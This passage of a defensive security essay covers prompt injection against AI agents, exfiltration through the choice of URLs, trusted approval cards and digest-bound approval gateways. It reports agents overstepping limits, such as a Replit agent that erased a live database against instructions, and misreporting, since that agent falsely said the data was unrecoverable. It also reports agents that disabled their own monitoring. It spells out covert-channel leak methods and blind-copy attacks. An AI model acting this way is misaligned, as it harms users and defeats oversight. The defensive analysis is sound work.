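| OpenAI | Fetches | Fetches if the crawler has recorded it, otherwise warns or looks elsewhere |
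| Anthropic's developer tool, August 2026 | Fetches | Fetches |
| Anthropic's chat app, since July 2026 | Fetches | Refuses, unless the user or a search also supplied it |

Zed's original rule guarantees that a person had the chance to look. The OpenAI and Anthropic rules guarantee that the model didn't write the address to carry a secret, even if the user is distracted. For the ordinary attack, in which the agent puts private text into an address, that guarantee seems clearly better than another approval card, although OpenAI's warning leaves the decision to the user when the address isn't in the record.

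The rules also differ in how much control they give an attacker over the set of permitted addresses. With OpenAI's rule, an attacker has to publish addresses in advance and wait for the crawler to find them. With Anthropic's developer tool, a page can supply new addresses on the spot. The chat app's rule is the strictest at step 3, but an agent that can't follow a link has to find the page through search or ask the user for the address.

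### What the choice of an address gives away

An agent that can't write an address still chooses one, and the choice can carry information. Suppose the agent may fetch any of n addresses, and an attacker can see which one it requests. One fetch then has n possible outcomes, so it can carry up to log₂ n bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of k fetches has nᵏ possible outcomes, which gives:

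maximum leak = log₂(nᵏ) = k × log₂ n bits

If the supplier's site has 1,000 product pages, n is 1,000 and each fetch can carry almost 10 bits. A nine-digit number, such as a US social security number, has a billion (1,000³) possible values, or about 30 bits, so three fetches are enough to reveal it. Five fetches can carry about 50 bits, which is roughly enough for a 16-digit payment card number, because the last digit is calculated from the other fifteen.

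These figures are upper limits, reached only if the model follows a code without mistakes and the attacker sees all the requests in the right order. Without any rule, an agent that could write 200 characters of an address from an alphabet of 64 symbols could send 1,200 bits in a single request. Limiting it to a choice among 1,000 addresses cuts that by a factor of about 120.

Still, small amounts of data can matter, as they did in Paul's demonstration. Rehberger described a similar method in 2023, and Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it as a remaining weakness. Rehberger also notes that a larger blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. With 36 addresses to choose from, each fetch carries about 5 bits.

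A person who approves each address separately may see nothing wrong. Each of the five cards would show a short, working address for a public page on the supplier's site, with no private text in it. The agent conveys the information through which five of the 1,000 pages it picks and the order it puts them in. The cards don't show the other 995 pages, and the user doesn't know the code. Product pages are also what a purchasing assistant should read, so even a careful person would probably approve all five.

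Some of this leakage can happen without an attacker. If the agent looks up only the products on the company's private list, the supplier can see from its logs which products the company cares about. Many companies wouldn't mind, but that information could be useful to the supplier in a negotiation.

Since a person can't spot the leak, protecting the data requires limiting k and n. Limiting the number of fetches, k, usually reduces the leak more, because the leak grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of n. Over five fetches, cutting the choice of addresses from 1,000 to 100 still allows 33 bits, enough for the nine-digit number. Allowing only two fetches, with all 1,000 addresses available, limits the leak to 20 bits, which would still narrow a billion possibilities to about a thousand.

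Anthropic's cap on fetches limits k, and its domain list limits n. The list can protect more than the formula suggests, because n includes only addresses whose requests the attacker can see. If no outsider can see the traffic to any domain on the list, the attacker learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode gets a similar result by limiting the agent to cached pages.

Rehberger suggests caching responses for a few minutes or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice. Either would hinder a scheme that spells out a message with a few dozen pages, because most messages repeat letters. Neither would make much difference with 1,000 pages, because five different pages fetched in a known order can still carry almost 50 bits. If the attacker also couldn't tell the order, the limit would fall to about 43 bits. Anthropic's tool already caches pages by default,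 but it does so to save time and avoid repeated requests, and newer versions let developers bypass the cache.

### Protecting the price list in other ways

The simplest alternative is to browse before the private data arrives. In the price-list task, the agent could fetch the supplier's page and the second address first, when the prompt contains only the user's request. The harness would turn fetching off before letting the agent read the price list. The requests at steps 2 and 3 couldn't reveal the prices, whichever addresses the agent chose, and the user wouldn't have to approve either request.

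This works only if the prompt contains no private data while the agent browses. The details that Paul extracted came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so a new chat can still contain private data unless the harness also turns memory off. Any instructions on the supplier's page would still be in the prompt when the price list arrived, so the image at step 4 and the email at step 5 would need the same controls as before.

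Some tasks can't run in this order. If the price list determines which products to look up, the agent needs at least part of the list before browsing. The user could supply the product codes without the prices, which would reveal the company's interests but keep its price limits private. Searching the web for the cause of an error in private code is harder, because the details that make the search useful may be the ones the user wants to protect.

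Another option is for the harness to ask for approval after the fetch. Once the supplier's text is in the prompt, the harness holds every action that could send data out until the user approves it. At step 3, it can show the user the second address and where it came from, the supplier's page. The user still can't tell whether the page is safe, but can now judge a specific action, proposed by an agent that has already read the page.

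This is a better place for the question than before the first fetch, and it would catch an address containing readable private text or a server with no obvious connection to the supplier. It wouldn't catch a leak through the choice of ordinary pages, so it also needs a limit on the number of fetches. It has to cover web searches too, because a search query is text that the model writes and sends to another company. In a long browsing task, the user would face almost as many questions as under Zed's original rule, unless the harness tracks which actions could have been influenced by outside content.

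Isolating the fetched content can avoid most of those questions. A separate model reads the supplier's page, with no access to the price list and no tool except fetching. It returns only fixed fields to the main agent, such as a product code, a price and a delivery date, and the harness rejects anything that doesn't fit. The main agent compares these values with the private list and never receives the supplier's wording. The separate model can fetch the second address without human approval because it has no private data to send.

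A malicious page could still make the reader return a false price, but a supplier can put a false price on its page without hijacking anything. The main agent's instructions to the reader need more care, because a reader that is told the company's maximum price could leak it. And if the main agent sees each result before choosing the next page for the reader to open, its choices can again reveal information about the price list. The harness can prevent this by having the main agent request all the products at once.

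The fields also have to stay narrow, because a free-text summary could carry the page's instructions straight to the main agent. Claude can already write code that filters a fetched page before the text enters its prompt. Anthropic offers this to keep relevant information and save tokens, and the filtered text may still contain instructions.

Isolation works well for prices and dates, but less well when the agent needs the supplier's exact words, for example to compare the terms of two contracts. The main agent then has to read an outsider's text while it holds the private list. For the price-list task, browsing first is probably the best choice, since it needs no second model and adds no questions before the email.

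## What must the approval screen show?

Even if the agent browses first, the price-list task still requires one approval, before the agent sends the email. The user sees only the approval card, not the tool call held in the harness. If the two differ, the user approves an email they have never seen.

### Three kinds of card

An agent-written card shows the agent's description of what it is about to do. A partial card shows a few real values from the tool call, such as the payee and the amount. For a trusted card, software that the agent cannot alter takes every value directly from the tool call.

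Suppose a hijacked agent adds a blind copy to the email, so that an outsider also receives the reply and any prices in it.

| Card | What the user sees | Can the user spot the copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-written | "Sending your reply to the supplier" | No |
| Partial | The supplier's address and the subject line | No |
| Trusted | Both addresses, the subject, the full text and any attachments | Yes, if they read the card |

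The agent-written card fails because the attacker has hijacked the model that writes it. It can also fail without an attacker, since the agent that tried to delete the wrong cluster job would presumably have described that job as the user's own.

An approval card that shows only some of an action's fields can be accurate, but an attacker who knows which fields it omits can put harmful details in them. The card may also show a different field from the one the system uses. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The card showed a name chosen by the merchant, but the system matched payees by a separate identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user.

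Browser agents have a similar problem, because whoever writes a web page also writes the labels on its buttons. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that instead reads the destination, recipient, amount and file from the form that the browser is about to submit. The design also tracks whether these values came from the user's instruction or from the page. In the price-list task, that would help a user notice an email recipient that only the supplier had mentioned.

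### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers have a rule for digital signatures called "what you see is what you sign". Nobody can check by eye what a digital signature covers, so the signer relies on a screen to show it. The rule fails when whoever controls the screen gains from a mismatch. Hardware wallets, which hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have their own displays so that a hacked computer can't show one payment while the wallet signs another. European payment rules similarly require that people see the amount and the payee while they authorise a remote payment.

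The untrusted party is the AI agent itself, which usually controls the chat window or terminal where the approval request appears. A more secure way to confirm, such as a passkey (a login key stored on a phone, for example), doesn't fix this, because the phone signs the request without displaying it and the user still relies on whatever the approval page shows.

The harness therefore has to control both what the card says and where it appears. Irshad and colleagues draw the card in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter. Kodathala and colleagues send it to the user's phone, but in their tests this gave no measurable advantage over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. Those tests didn't include tampering with the computer's display, so a separate phone may still be worth using where malware is a concern.

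### Testing the cards

Kodathala and colleagues tried a blind-copy attack on 15 language models acting as approvers. The user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent requested approval to send the email with a blind copy to an outside address, but its otherwise accurate description did not disclose the copy. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the description. One model's stated reason was that the action "matches the user's request exactly".

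The same models also judged a trusted card for the same email. The card named both recipients in its title, gave the number of recipients in a warning line, and showed the agent's description in a box marked as untrusted. All 15 refused. The model that had earlier reported an exact match now flagged a recipient the user had never requested.

The full test had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that might look suspicious. Each model, drawn from nine vendors in all, judged every request four times in each format. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. The weakest model with the trusted card refused 90%, compared with 52% for the best model with only the description.

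How much the card helped depended on the attack. From the description alone, the models never caught a hidden recipient or a false account of the action, because the description showed no sign of either. With the card, they caught all of these. They caught look-alike web addresses 96% of the time even from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there. With the card, the hardest attacks to catch were those that swapped one value for another, and the models accepted some swaps that looked plausible.

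The extra detail also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while the description led them to refuse none. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text for message bodies. The models objected to that text in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been 2%. The rate in a real product would probably be lower than 16%, but a card that shows raw data the approver doesn't expect could cause the same problem.

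Another experiment replayed 609 pairs of a user's task and an injected one from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. In each pair, the agent requested the injected action while claiming to do the user's task. The approver was a program that compared the card with the action the user's task called for. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with an agent-written card and 3% with a trusted one. The attacks that succeeded with the trusted card all used actions that the system allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. Kodathala and colleagues treat the program's performance as an upper bound because it had the correct answer in advance.

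They also simulated an approver that believes the agent's description whenever it is on screen. The trusted card protected that approver no better than the agent-written one, and attacks again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the description cut this to 5%. The 15 language models didn't have this weakness, since removing the description changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of them. People might believe the description too, so it seems safer to leave it out when the card is clear without it.

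A third simulated approver missed details at assumed rates. It let through 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card.

None of these experiments involved human subjects. The figures show how much information a card gives an approver, but they don't measure how often people would catch the attacks. Irshad and colleagues also used a simulated user. Their browser design cut attack success from 68–100%, depending on the model, to zero, and 78% of legitimate tasks still finished.

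### Rules for drawing the card

A trusted card can contain the right data and still mislead if the layout is careless. Kodathala and colleagues use these rules:

- Show values with their types and put text in quotation marks, so that the word "true" looks different from a setting that is switched on.
- Treat every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target, list all of them in the title, and check for recipients the user hasn't written to before.
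- Mark invisible characters, replace long runs of blank ones with a count, and cut long values short with a button to expand them.
- Keep field names that the agent chose in a separate section, where the user won't mistake them for the card's own labels.
- Flag any command that contains code to run on the spot.
- Collapse the agent's explanation and label it untrusted.

Different actions should also never produce the same approval card. Kodathala and colleagues found this failure in the Model Context Protocol's form for asking users questions. A server wrote the message, and the protocol's software kit passed it on unchanged. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Under the specification, developers are already supposed to use a different mode for sensitive questions.

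For ordinary tool calls, the Model Context Protocol specification (2025) recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data exfiltration. The first version (2024) gave the same advice. Because this is a "SHOULD", whereas the neighbouring rules for servers are a "MUST", an application can comply with the protocol while showing only the tool's name.

Even an application that follows the advice can hide the data it is about to send. In April 2025, Willison published a picture of a tool dialog in which the "Run tool" button was visible but the outgoing data was too far to the right to see. Wrapping long lines would have fixed that. In the same post, Willison points out that some applications show a tool's description at first but don't tell users if it later changes. The tool's supplier writes that description, so the approval screen shouldn't present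 it as fact.

### Do people notice a changed detail?

Banks faced this question before AI agents existed. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied a system in which the bank texts the customer a code and the details of a transfer. If the details are right, the customer types the code into the bank's website. The text shows the transfer the bank received, so the customer can spot a change even if it was made by malware on their own computer.

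*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of users approved a transfer without noticing that half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

An approval screen that also speaks the details may help people notice changes. Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, asked ten students to check transfers on a simulated security device. Seven missed a single changed digit when the device only displayed the number, and four missed it when the device also spoke it. All ten used the silent version first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. In a larger online trial, 12% noticed an altered number when it was only displayed, and 33% noticed when it was also spoken. Many of these participants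 were probably clicking through to get paid for taking part, so the low rates may be a poor guide to how well people check transfers of their own money.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick recommended a different device, which many German banks already used. The customer retypes some of the transfer details into the device, which calculates a code from them. If the bank received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank cancels the transfer. A careless customer is therefore more likely to cancel a good transfer than to approve a bad one.

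Retyping can also draw attention to a suspicious detail. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues recruited people to review online games and showed them what looked like a software installation dialog. When the publisher's name was a misspelling of Microsoft, 53 of 87 people (61%) who saw an ordinary dialog installed the software, compared with 31 of 96 (32%) who had to retype the name first. Retyping made little difference when the name was correct, so it wasn't simply putting people off.

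Some people noticed the false name and installed the software anyway. Of the 31 who retyped the name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick it out from a list. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A card that shows an odd value may also need to explain why that value matters.

In another of their experiments, people dismissed the same dialog repeatedly before an instruction to answer "no" appeared in a field they had learned to ignore. With the plain dialog, 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow text on a black background raised this only to 15%, but requiring people to retype the field raised it to 73%. Retyping was the slowest method in the installation test, so it seems best to keep it for rare, serious actions such as paying a new account.

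A user who retypes an account number from the approval card may be copying an attacker's number. A better design has the user enter the number from their own records and the harness compare it with the one on the card.

People catch more errors when they have something to compare against, as a study of voting machines shows. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues had 241 people vote on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% looked over the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. When voters had a written list of candidates to vote for and a spoken reminder to check, 73% of those who voted according to the list reported the error.

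In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum (2022) went further and required people to check their ballots against the list they had voted from. They made four errors in 1,440 contests. People can evidently do this kind of check, but most don't unless someone asks them to.

An approval card can show the user's original request next to the action so that the two are easier to compare. The harness can also do some of the comparing. If the user typed the supplier's email address, the harness can check it against the recipient's address character by character and flag any difference. Alzomai and colleagues proposed a similar check for banking, in which a phone compares the transfer on the computer screen with the bank's text message.

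### When every detail is correct

Sometimes the action on the card looks fine and the problem is in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a card listing them accurately gives the user no reason to refuse.

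Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, 20 per screen, to judge six harmless requests and six unsafe ones. The most detailed screens showed the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps, either as a log in time order or with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the consequence. In the auditor example, the reviewer learned from that statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

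| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values from the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact values, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 43% of unsafe requests even when they could see the exact values. Two thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognized as violations only by someone who knew the earlier steps, so for those the exact values weren't enough.

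Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either detailed screen. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most users would meet, so the volunteers may have been more suspicious than users normally are.

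The user also has to trust the statement itself, which comes from software that tracks which files the agent made from which data. In separate tests, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues want a further study of whether people catch wrong ones. In the meantime, they link every statement to the logged steps behind it.

### Payloads too long to read

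A person can check an email with two recipients but is unlikely to read a 2,000-line script before approving it. Showing the whole script on the approval card therefore doesn't help much, and shortening it hides part of what the person is approving. The usual alternatives are a summary, a preview, or a difference view, which shows only what has changed.

A summary is the quickest to read, but if the agent writes it, the card again shows the agent's own account of the action. Using a separate model is a little safer, but that model has to read the payload, which may contain injected instructions for it too. Ordinary software can reliably report simple facts, such as that an action changes 14 files, deletes two and contacts one outside server, but it can't assess whether the changes are a good idea.

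Difference views work well for small edits to long files. If the agent changes one payment term in a forty-page contract, the user can check that line in a few seconds. The harness has to make the comparison itself from the stored version, because the agent could be wrong about what the file used to say. A difference view helps much less with a complete rewrite, or when the agent has also reformatted the document and the one important change is among hundreds of trivial ones. It also leaves out the surrounding text, so the user may not see that another clause depends on the changed term.

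A preview shows an email or document roughly as the recipient will see it. This is easier to judge than raw data and would probably prevent many needless refusals. But it hides whatever the recipient wouldn't see, including blind copies and the real destinations of links, so the approval screen has to list these separately. The preview also must not load remote images, because that would send out a request before the user has answered, as happened with Notion.

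Scripts are harder to describe on an approval screen because a command's text may not reveal what it will do. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes approvals that record the agent's initial command but not the further effects it triggers. The paper also cites reports of coding agents whose prompts showed a file inside the project while a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, sent the change elsewhere. The harness can fix the symbolic link problem by following links before it displays the approval card, but it generally can't list everything a script might do.

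A trial run on a copy of the files would show the user what the script changes there. The script could still behave differently on the real system, for example if it checks the date or downloads something new, so the result is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

Encoded data may be impossible for the approver to read. The harness can decode common formats and show the result, but it can't do that with an encrypted file or a format it doesn't recognise. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a design by Weng in which the card shows every security-relevant fact that the software can reliably extract and marks whatever it can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. This tells the approver what the software couldn't check, but it could lead to many approval requests. Irshad and colleagues note that Weng's design produced too many in tests on shell commands.

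When neither the user nor the software can tell what a payload will do, it is usually better to limit what it can do. The harness could run a script with no network access and let it change files in only one folder, then show those limits on the card. The user can understand the limits without reading any code, and they hold even if the script contains something unexpected. If the script needs the internet, the harness can allow it to contact only one server and name that server on the card. Such limits don't help with an encrypted attachment to an outsider, because the harm would come from its contents, so the harness should refuse to send it unless the agent can supply a readable version.

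## How can an approval be tied to the action that runs?

After the user approves the supplier email, software still has to send exactly that email, once, to the recipients on the card. The approval is only as reliable as that software and the mechanism that made the agent stop and ask.

### Who holds the gate

At a model-triggered gate, the model decides when to ask for approval. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, published the instructions that OpenAI's browser agent Operator had in January 2025. Operator was instructed to ask the user "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding goods to a cart. It was also instructed to ask before following instructions from emails or websites.

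A model with these instructions can still fail to ask, because it may lose track of them during a long run or misjudge which step is final. The rule about emails and websites protects least after an injection succeeds, because the model is then following the attacker's instructions. Reliability can also decline over time. Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that providers retire model versions and that a prompt edit that fixes one case often breaks another, so an agent that asked reliably last month can stop asking although nobody meant to change the rule.

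UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a case from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit had been told repeatedly not to change any code, but it had working credentials for the live database. It erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

At a harness-enforced gate, the software that runs the agent (the harness) holds the call whether or not the model requests approval. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, for example, a policy can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action at eight defined points, and the harness applies the verdict. The specification also covers failures of the policy check itself, which should not let the action go ahead.

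The model also shouldn't decide which calls need approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns against relying on a language model to rate a request's risk if that model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, since the content could mislead it into rating the request as harmless. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's rating as optional advice.

Telling the model to ask for confirmation is still useful because it may detect a problem that no rule anticipated, such as two contacts with similar names. But its requests should add to the harness's gates, never replace them.

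### Approvals the agent can give itself

A harness-enforced gate resembles a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use protected data. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must run on every attempt, resist tampering by the programs it checks, and be small enough for people to test thoroughly. The first requirement, called complete mediation, determines where gates must go. The third is a reason to build the gate from ordinary code, because nobody can test a language model's behaviour exhaustively.

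A confirmation gate resists tampering if the agent can't approve its own actions. An agent that can edit the file listing its standing permissions, or read the inbox that receives the user's confirmation codes, can produce its own approval. The gate then stops an agent that waits for an answer but adds no protection against a hijacked one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring around them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

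Approval in a chat channel has a related weakness, because anyone who can write there can give it. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. One agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but the outsider who had requested the reset gave both confirmations. Two other agents rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify their owner by asking an account that might have been compromised.

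Kodathala and colleagues compare approvals with the second step of a login. A code sent to a phone helps because someone who has stolen the password doesn't have the phone. But if the user types the password and the code into a fake website, the thief gets both. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

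### The payment precedent

European banks already have to link approvals to actions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires each code that authorises a remote payment to be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. If a customer approves several payments together, the code covers the total and the named payees.

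The regulation also requires the parts of a login to be independent, so that breaking one doesn't weaken the others. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, and the law firm Dudkowiak expects the replacement to apply from about 2028.

Most of the danger in a payment comes from two fields. More fields can do harm in an email, including hidden recipients, attachments and the text, so its approval has to cover every argument in the tool call.

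### One email through a bound gate

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design, Agent Step-Up, that binds each approval to a complete tool call. It puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The supplier email would pass through it as follows:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway. The gateway holds the credentials for the mail server, and the agent has only a token for its session.
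2. The gateway normalises the call, which means rewriting it in one standard form. It puts email addresses in lower case, writes file paths out in full and rejects any argument the tool doesn't declare.
3. It computes a digest of the normalised call. A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find two different calls with the same one.
4. A policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. The user has never written to this supplier before, so the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
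5. The user's phone loads the approval card directly from the gateway.
6. If the user approves, the phone signs the approval with a passkey that the agent doesn't have.
7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email.

In symbols, the phone signs a message that contains c:

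h = SHA-256(normalised call)

c = SHA-256(label, h, reference number, nonce, g)

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing digests. The nonce is a random number that the gateway uses only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time, or empty if there is none. If the agent adds a hidden recipient after the user clicks to approve, h changes and the signature no longer matches the call.

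The gateway sends its own stored copy of the email, so it doesn't rely on the agent to send the same one again. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway reports a mismatch and nothing runs.

Normalising matters because two programs can write the same call with its fields in different orders, which would give it two digests. UCP, a protocol for online shopping that works with the payment design below, requires a standard form because signed approvals pass through several systems and may need checking months later. Normalising too aggressively would be worse than not normalising, because two calls with different effects could get the same digest.

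The gateway has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could both pass the check, and the supplier would get two emails. The single step guarantees at most one attempt, so if the gateway crashes after marking the approval but before sending the email, the user may have to approve again.

Approvals also need an expiry time, because the facts behind a decision can change. The UT Austin slides suggest 15 minutes in their example. They also recommend checking the relevant facts again just before the action runs. For instance, a person approves publishing a quiz on condition that no student has attempted it, and the software checks this again before publishing. If something has changed, the software should stop and prepare a new request. Similarly, the supplier email could be approved on condition that nobody else replies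 in the meantime.

A digest covers only what the designer puts into it. If the email has an attachment and the digest covers only the file's path, the agent can still change the file's contents after approval. The quiz example avoids this by including a digest of the questions themselves.

In scripted tests with a simulated approver, Kodathala and colleagues compared Agent Step-Up with approval of a whole run or session. They tried four attacks: changing the arguments after approval, reusing an approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file path. All four worked every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never worked against Agent Step-Up. Agent Step-Up adds a few milliseconds of processing per action, so almost all the delay is the time the person takes to decide.

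They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that the design binds approvals to actions and uses each approval at most once. The proof of binding assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register its first passkey, and that the page on the phone shows the action it asks the phone to sign. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack on the binding, but the proof of single use needs none of them.

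### Microsoft's design and the Agent Payments Protocol

Microsoft (2026) presents its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as a way to enforce fixed rules on agents' actions. The toolkit has a similar approval design, which Kodathala and colleagues found to be the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval can be used only once, and a language model's opinion can't replace a required human approval. The toolkit formats some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so a program written in another language could compute a different digest for the same action. That would block a legitimate action but wouldn't let a changed one through.

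The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties the user's approval to the merchant's offer. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the checkout, which fixes what the user is buying and on what terms. The user then signs two authorisations, called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a digest of the signed checkout. The merchant recomputes the digest before completing the sale, and it won't match if the agent or the merchant has changed the order.

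The protocol treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so the screen where the user signs must run ordinary code with no language model. Kodathala and colleagues tried to break the binding in the protocol's reference software, and every attempt failed.

| | Agent Step-Up | Microsoft | Agent Payments Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the approval covers | The whole normalised call | The whole action | A checkout signed by the merchant |
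| Does the approver sign it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where the user sees the card | On a phone, from the gateway | Left to the application | On a screen with no language model behind it |
| Remaining weakness | Relies on an honest approval page | No cap on pending requests | Total spending is capped only if the developer keeps a running count |

The main practical difference is the signature. Without one, a company can still tie an approval to an action for its own purposes, but an outsider has to trust the company's claim that the user approved. That is probably enough for internal email, but a disputed payment may need better evidence.

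### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most developers use the approval feature of a runtime, the ready-made software on which they build an agent, rather than build a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine with a stand-in for the model, so that the results depended only on the software, and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it. Some runtimes have more than one approval feature, and one has none.

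They could measure binding in eight cases. Three passed, one was partial and four failed.

| Approval feature | Result | What happens after approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed |
| AutoGen's code approval | Pass | Runs exactly the code that the user approved |
| Model Context Protocol SDK | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
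| Google ADK | Partial | Rejects mismatched replies, but anyone who can write to its session store can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever arguments the saved state contains |
| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever arguments the saved state contains |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's pre-tool hook | Fail | Later code can change arguments that earlier code approved |

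The severity of a failure depends on who can reach the saved state or the function that resumes a run. If only a trusted server can reach either, an outsider may have no way to change the action. Kodathala and colleagues rate the CrewAI gap as low severity. With Agno, they were able to change the action through its documented remote interface, including in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested. An earlier public report had listed the problem only up to version 3.0.9.

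A gate can pass this test and still be unsafe in other ways. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed, but Khan had found that its pause let a parallel action run before anyone answered. The Model Context Protocol's software keeps the arguments fixed, but it can relay a question that omits the payee.

In five runtimes, an approval worked only once in normal operation, but if someone restored an earlier saved state and resumed the run, the action ran again. The approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own, so restoring the state also restored the unused approval. The approval features of AutoGen and CrewAI avoided this by requiring a new approval for every call.

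None of the runtimes produced a record that a third party could verify, judging by their programming interfaces. They generally store an approval as an unsigned value, such as "true", which anyone with write access could have put there.

The audit also counts every approval function that runs inside the agent's own process as within the agent's reach. This standard is strict, because a coding agent that can run commands on the same computer might be able to alter the harness's memory, but an agent that can only fetch pages and send email has no obvious way to do so. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so it doesn't show how well those products tie approvals to the actions that run.

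Developers can close several of the gaps themselves by storing each approval with a nonce and resuming runs only from a trusted service. They must also apply the check wherever someone can approve an action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source web publishing project, describes a digest check that was present on one approval screen but missing from another. It also reports that the software continued if it failed to save an approval, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had allowed it.

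### Standing permissions

An approval for a single call fixes every argument of that call. A standing permission, such as "always allow", is also an approval, but it leaves some or all arguments open for later calls, and it matters which ones. Payment rules offer several precedents, since they let banks skip the usual authentication in certain cases.

| Permission | What stays fixed | What can vary | Limits |
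| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One exact approval | Everything | Nothing | One use, short expiry |
| Recurring payment (EU) | Amount and payee | Date | The customer authenticates again to change the series |
| Trusted payee (EU) | Payee | Amount | The customer authenticates to change the list |
| Low-value payment (EU) | Neither amount nor payee | Both | €30 each, and either €100 in total or five payments since the last authentication |
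| "Allow similar" in Agent Step-Up | Tool, recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses | Amounts and free text | Caps on amount and text length, number of uses, total and expiry |
| "Always allow" for a tool | Tool | Every argument | Often none |

In Agent Step-Up, the gateway bases the standing permission on the action the user has just approved. The user signs the permission along with that action, so the agent can't widen it later. For payments, keeping the account fixed and capping the amount removes most of the danger.

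The same arrangement protects email less well, because the free text may be the dangerous part. Suppose the user approves a polite reply to the supplier and ticks "allow similar". The agent can now send the supplier any other message within the length limit, even if it includes the company's maximum price. The formal proof doesn't cover text that a standing permission leaves open. For email, it seems safest to offer standing permissions only for recipients who may see everything the agent can read.

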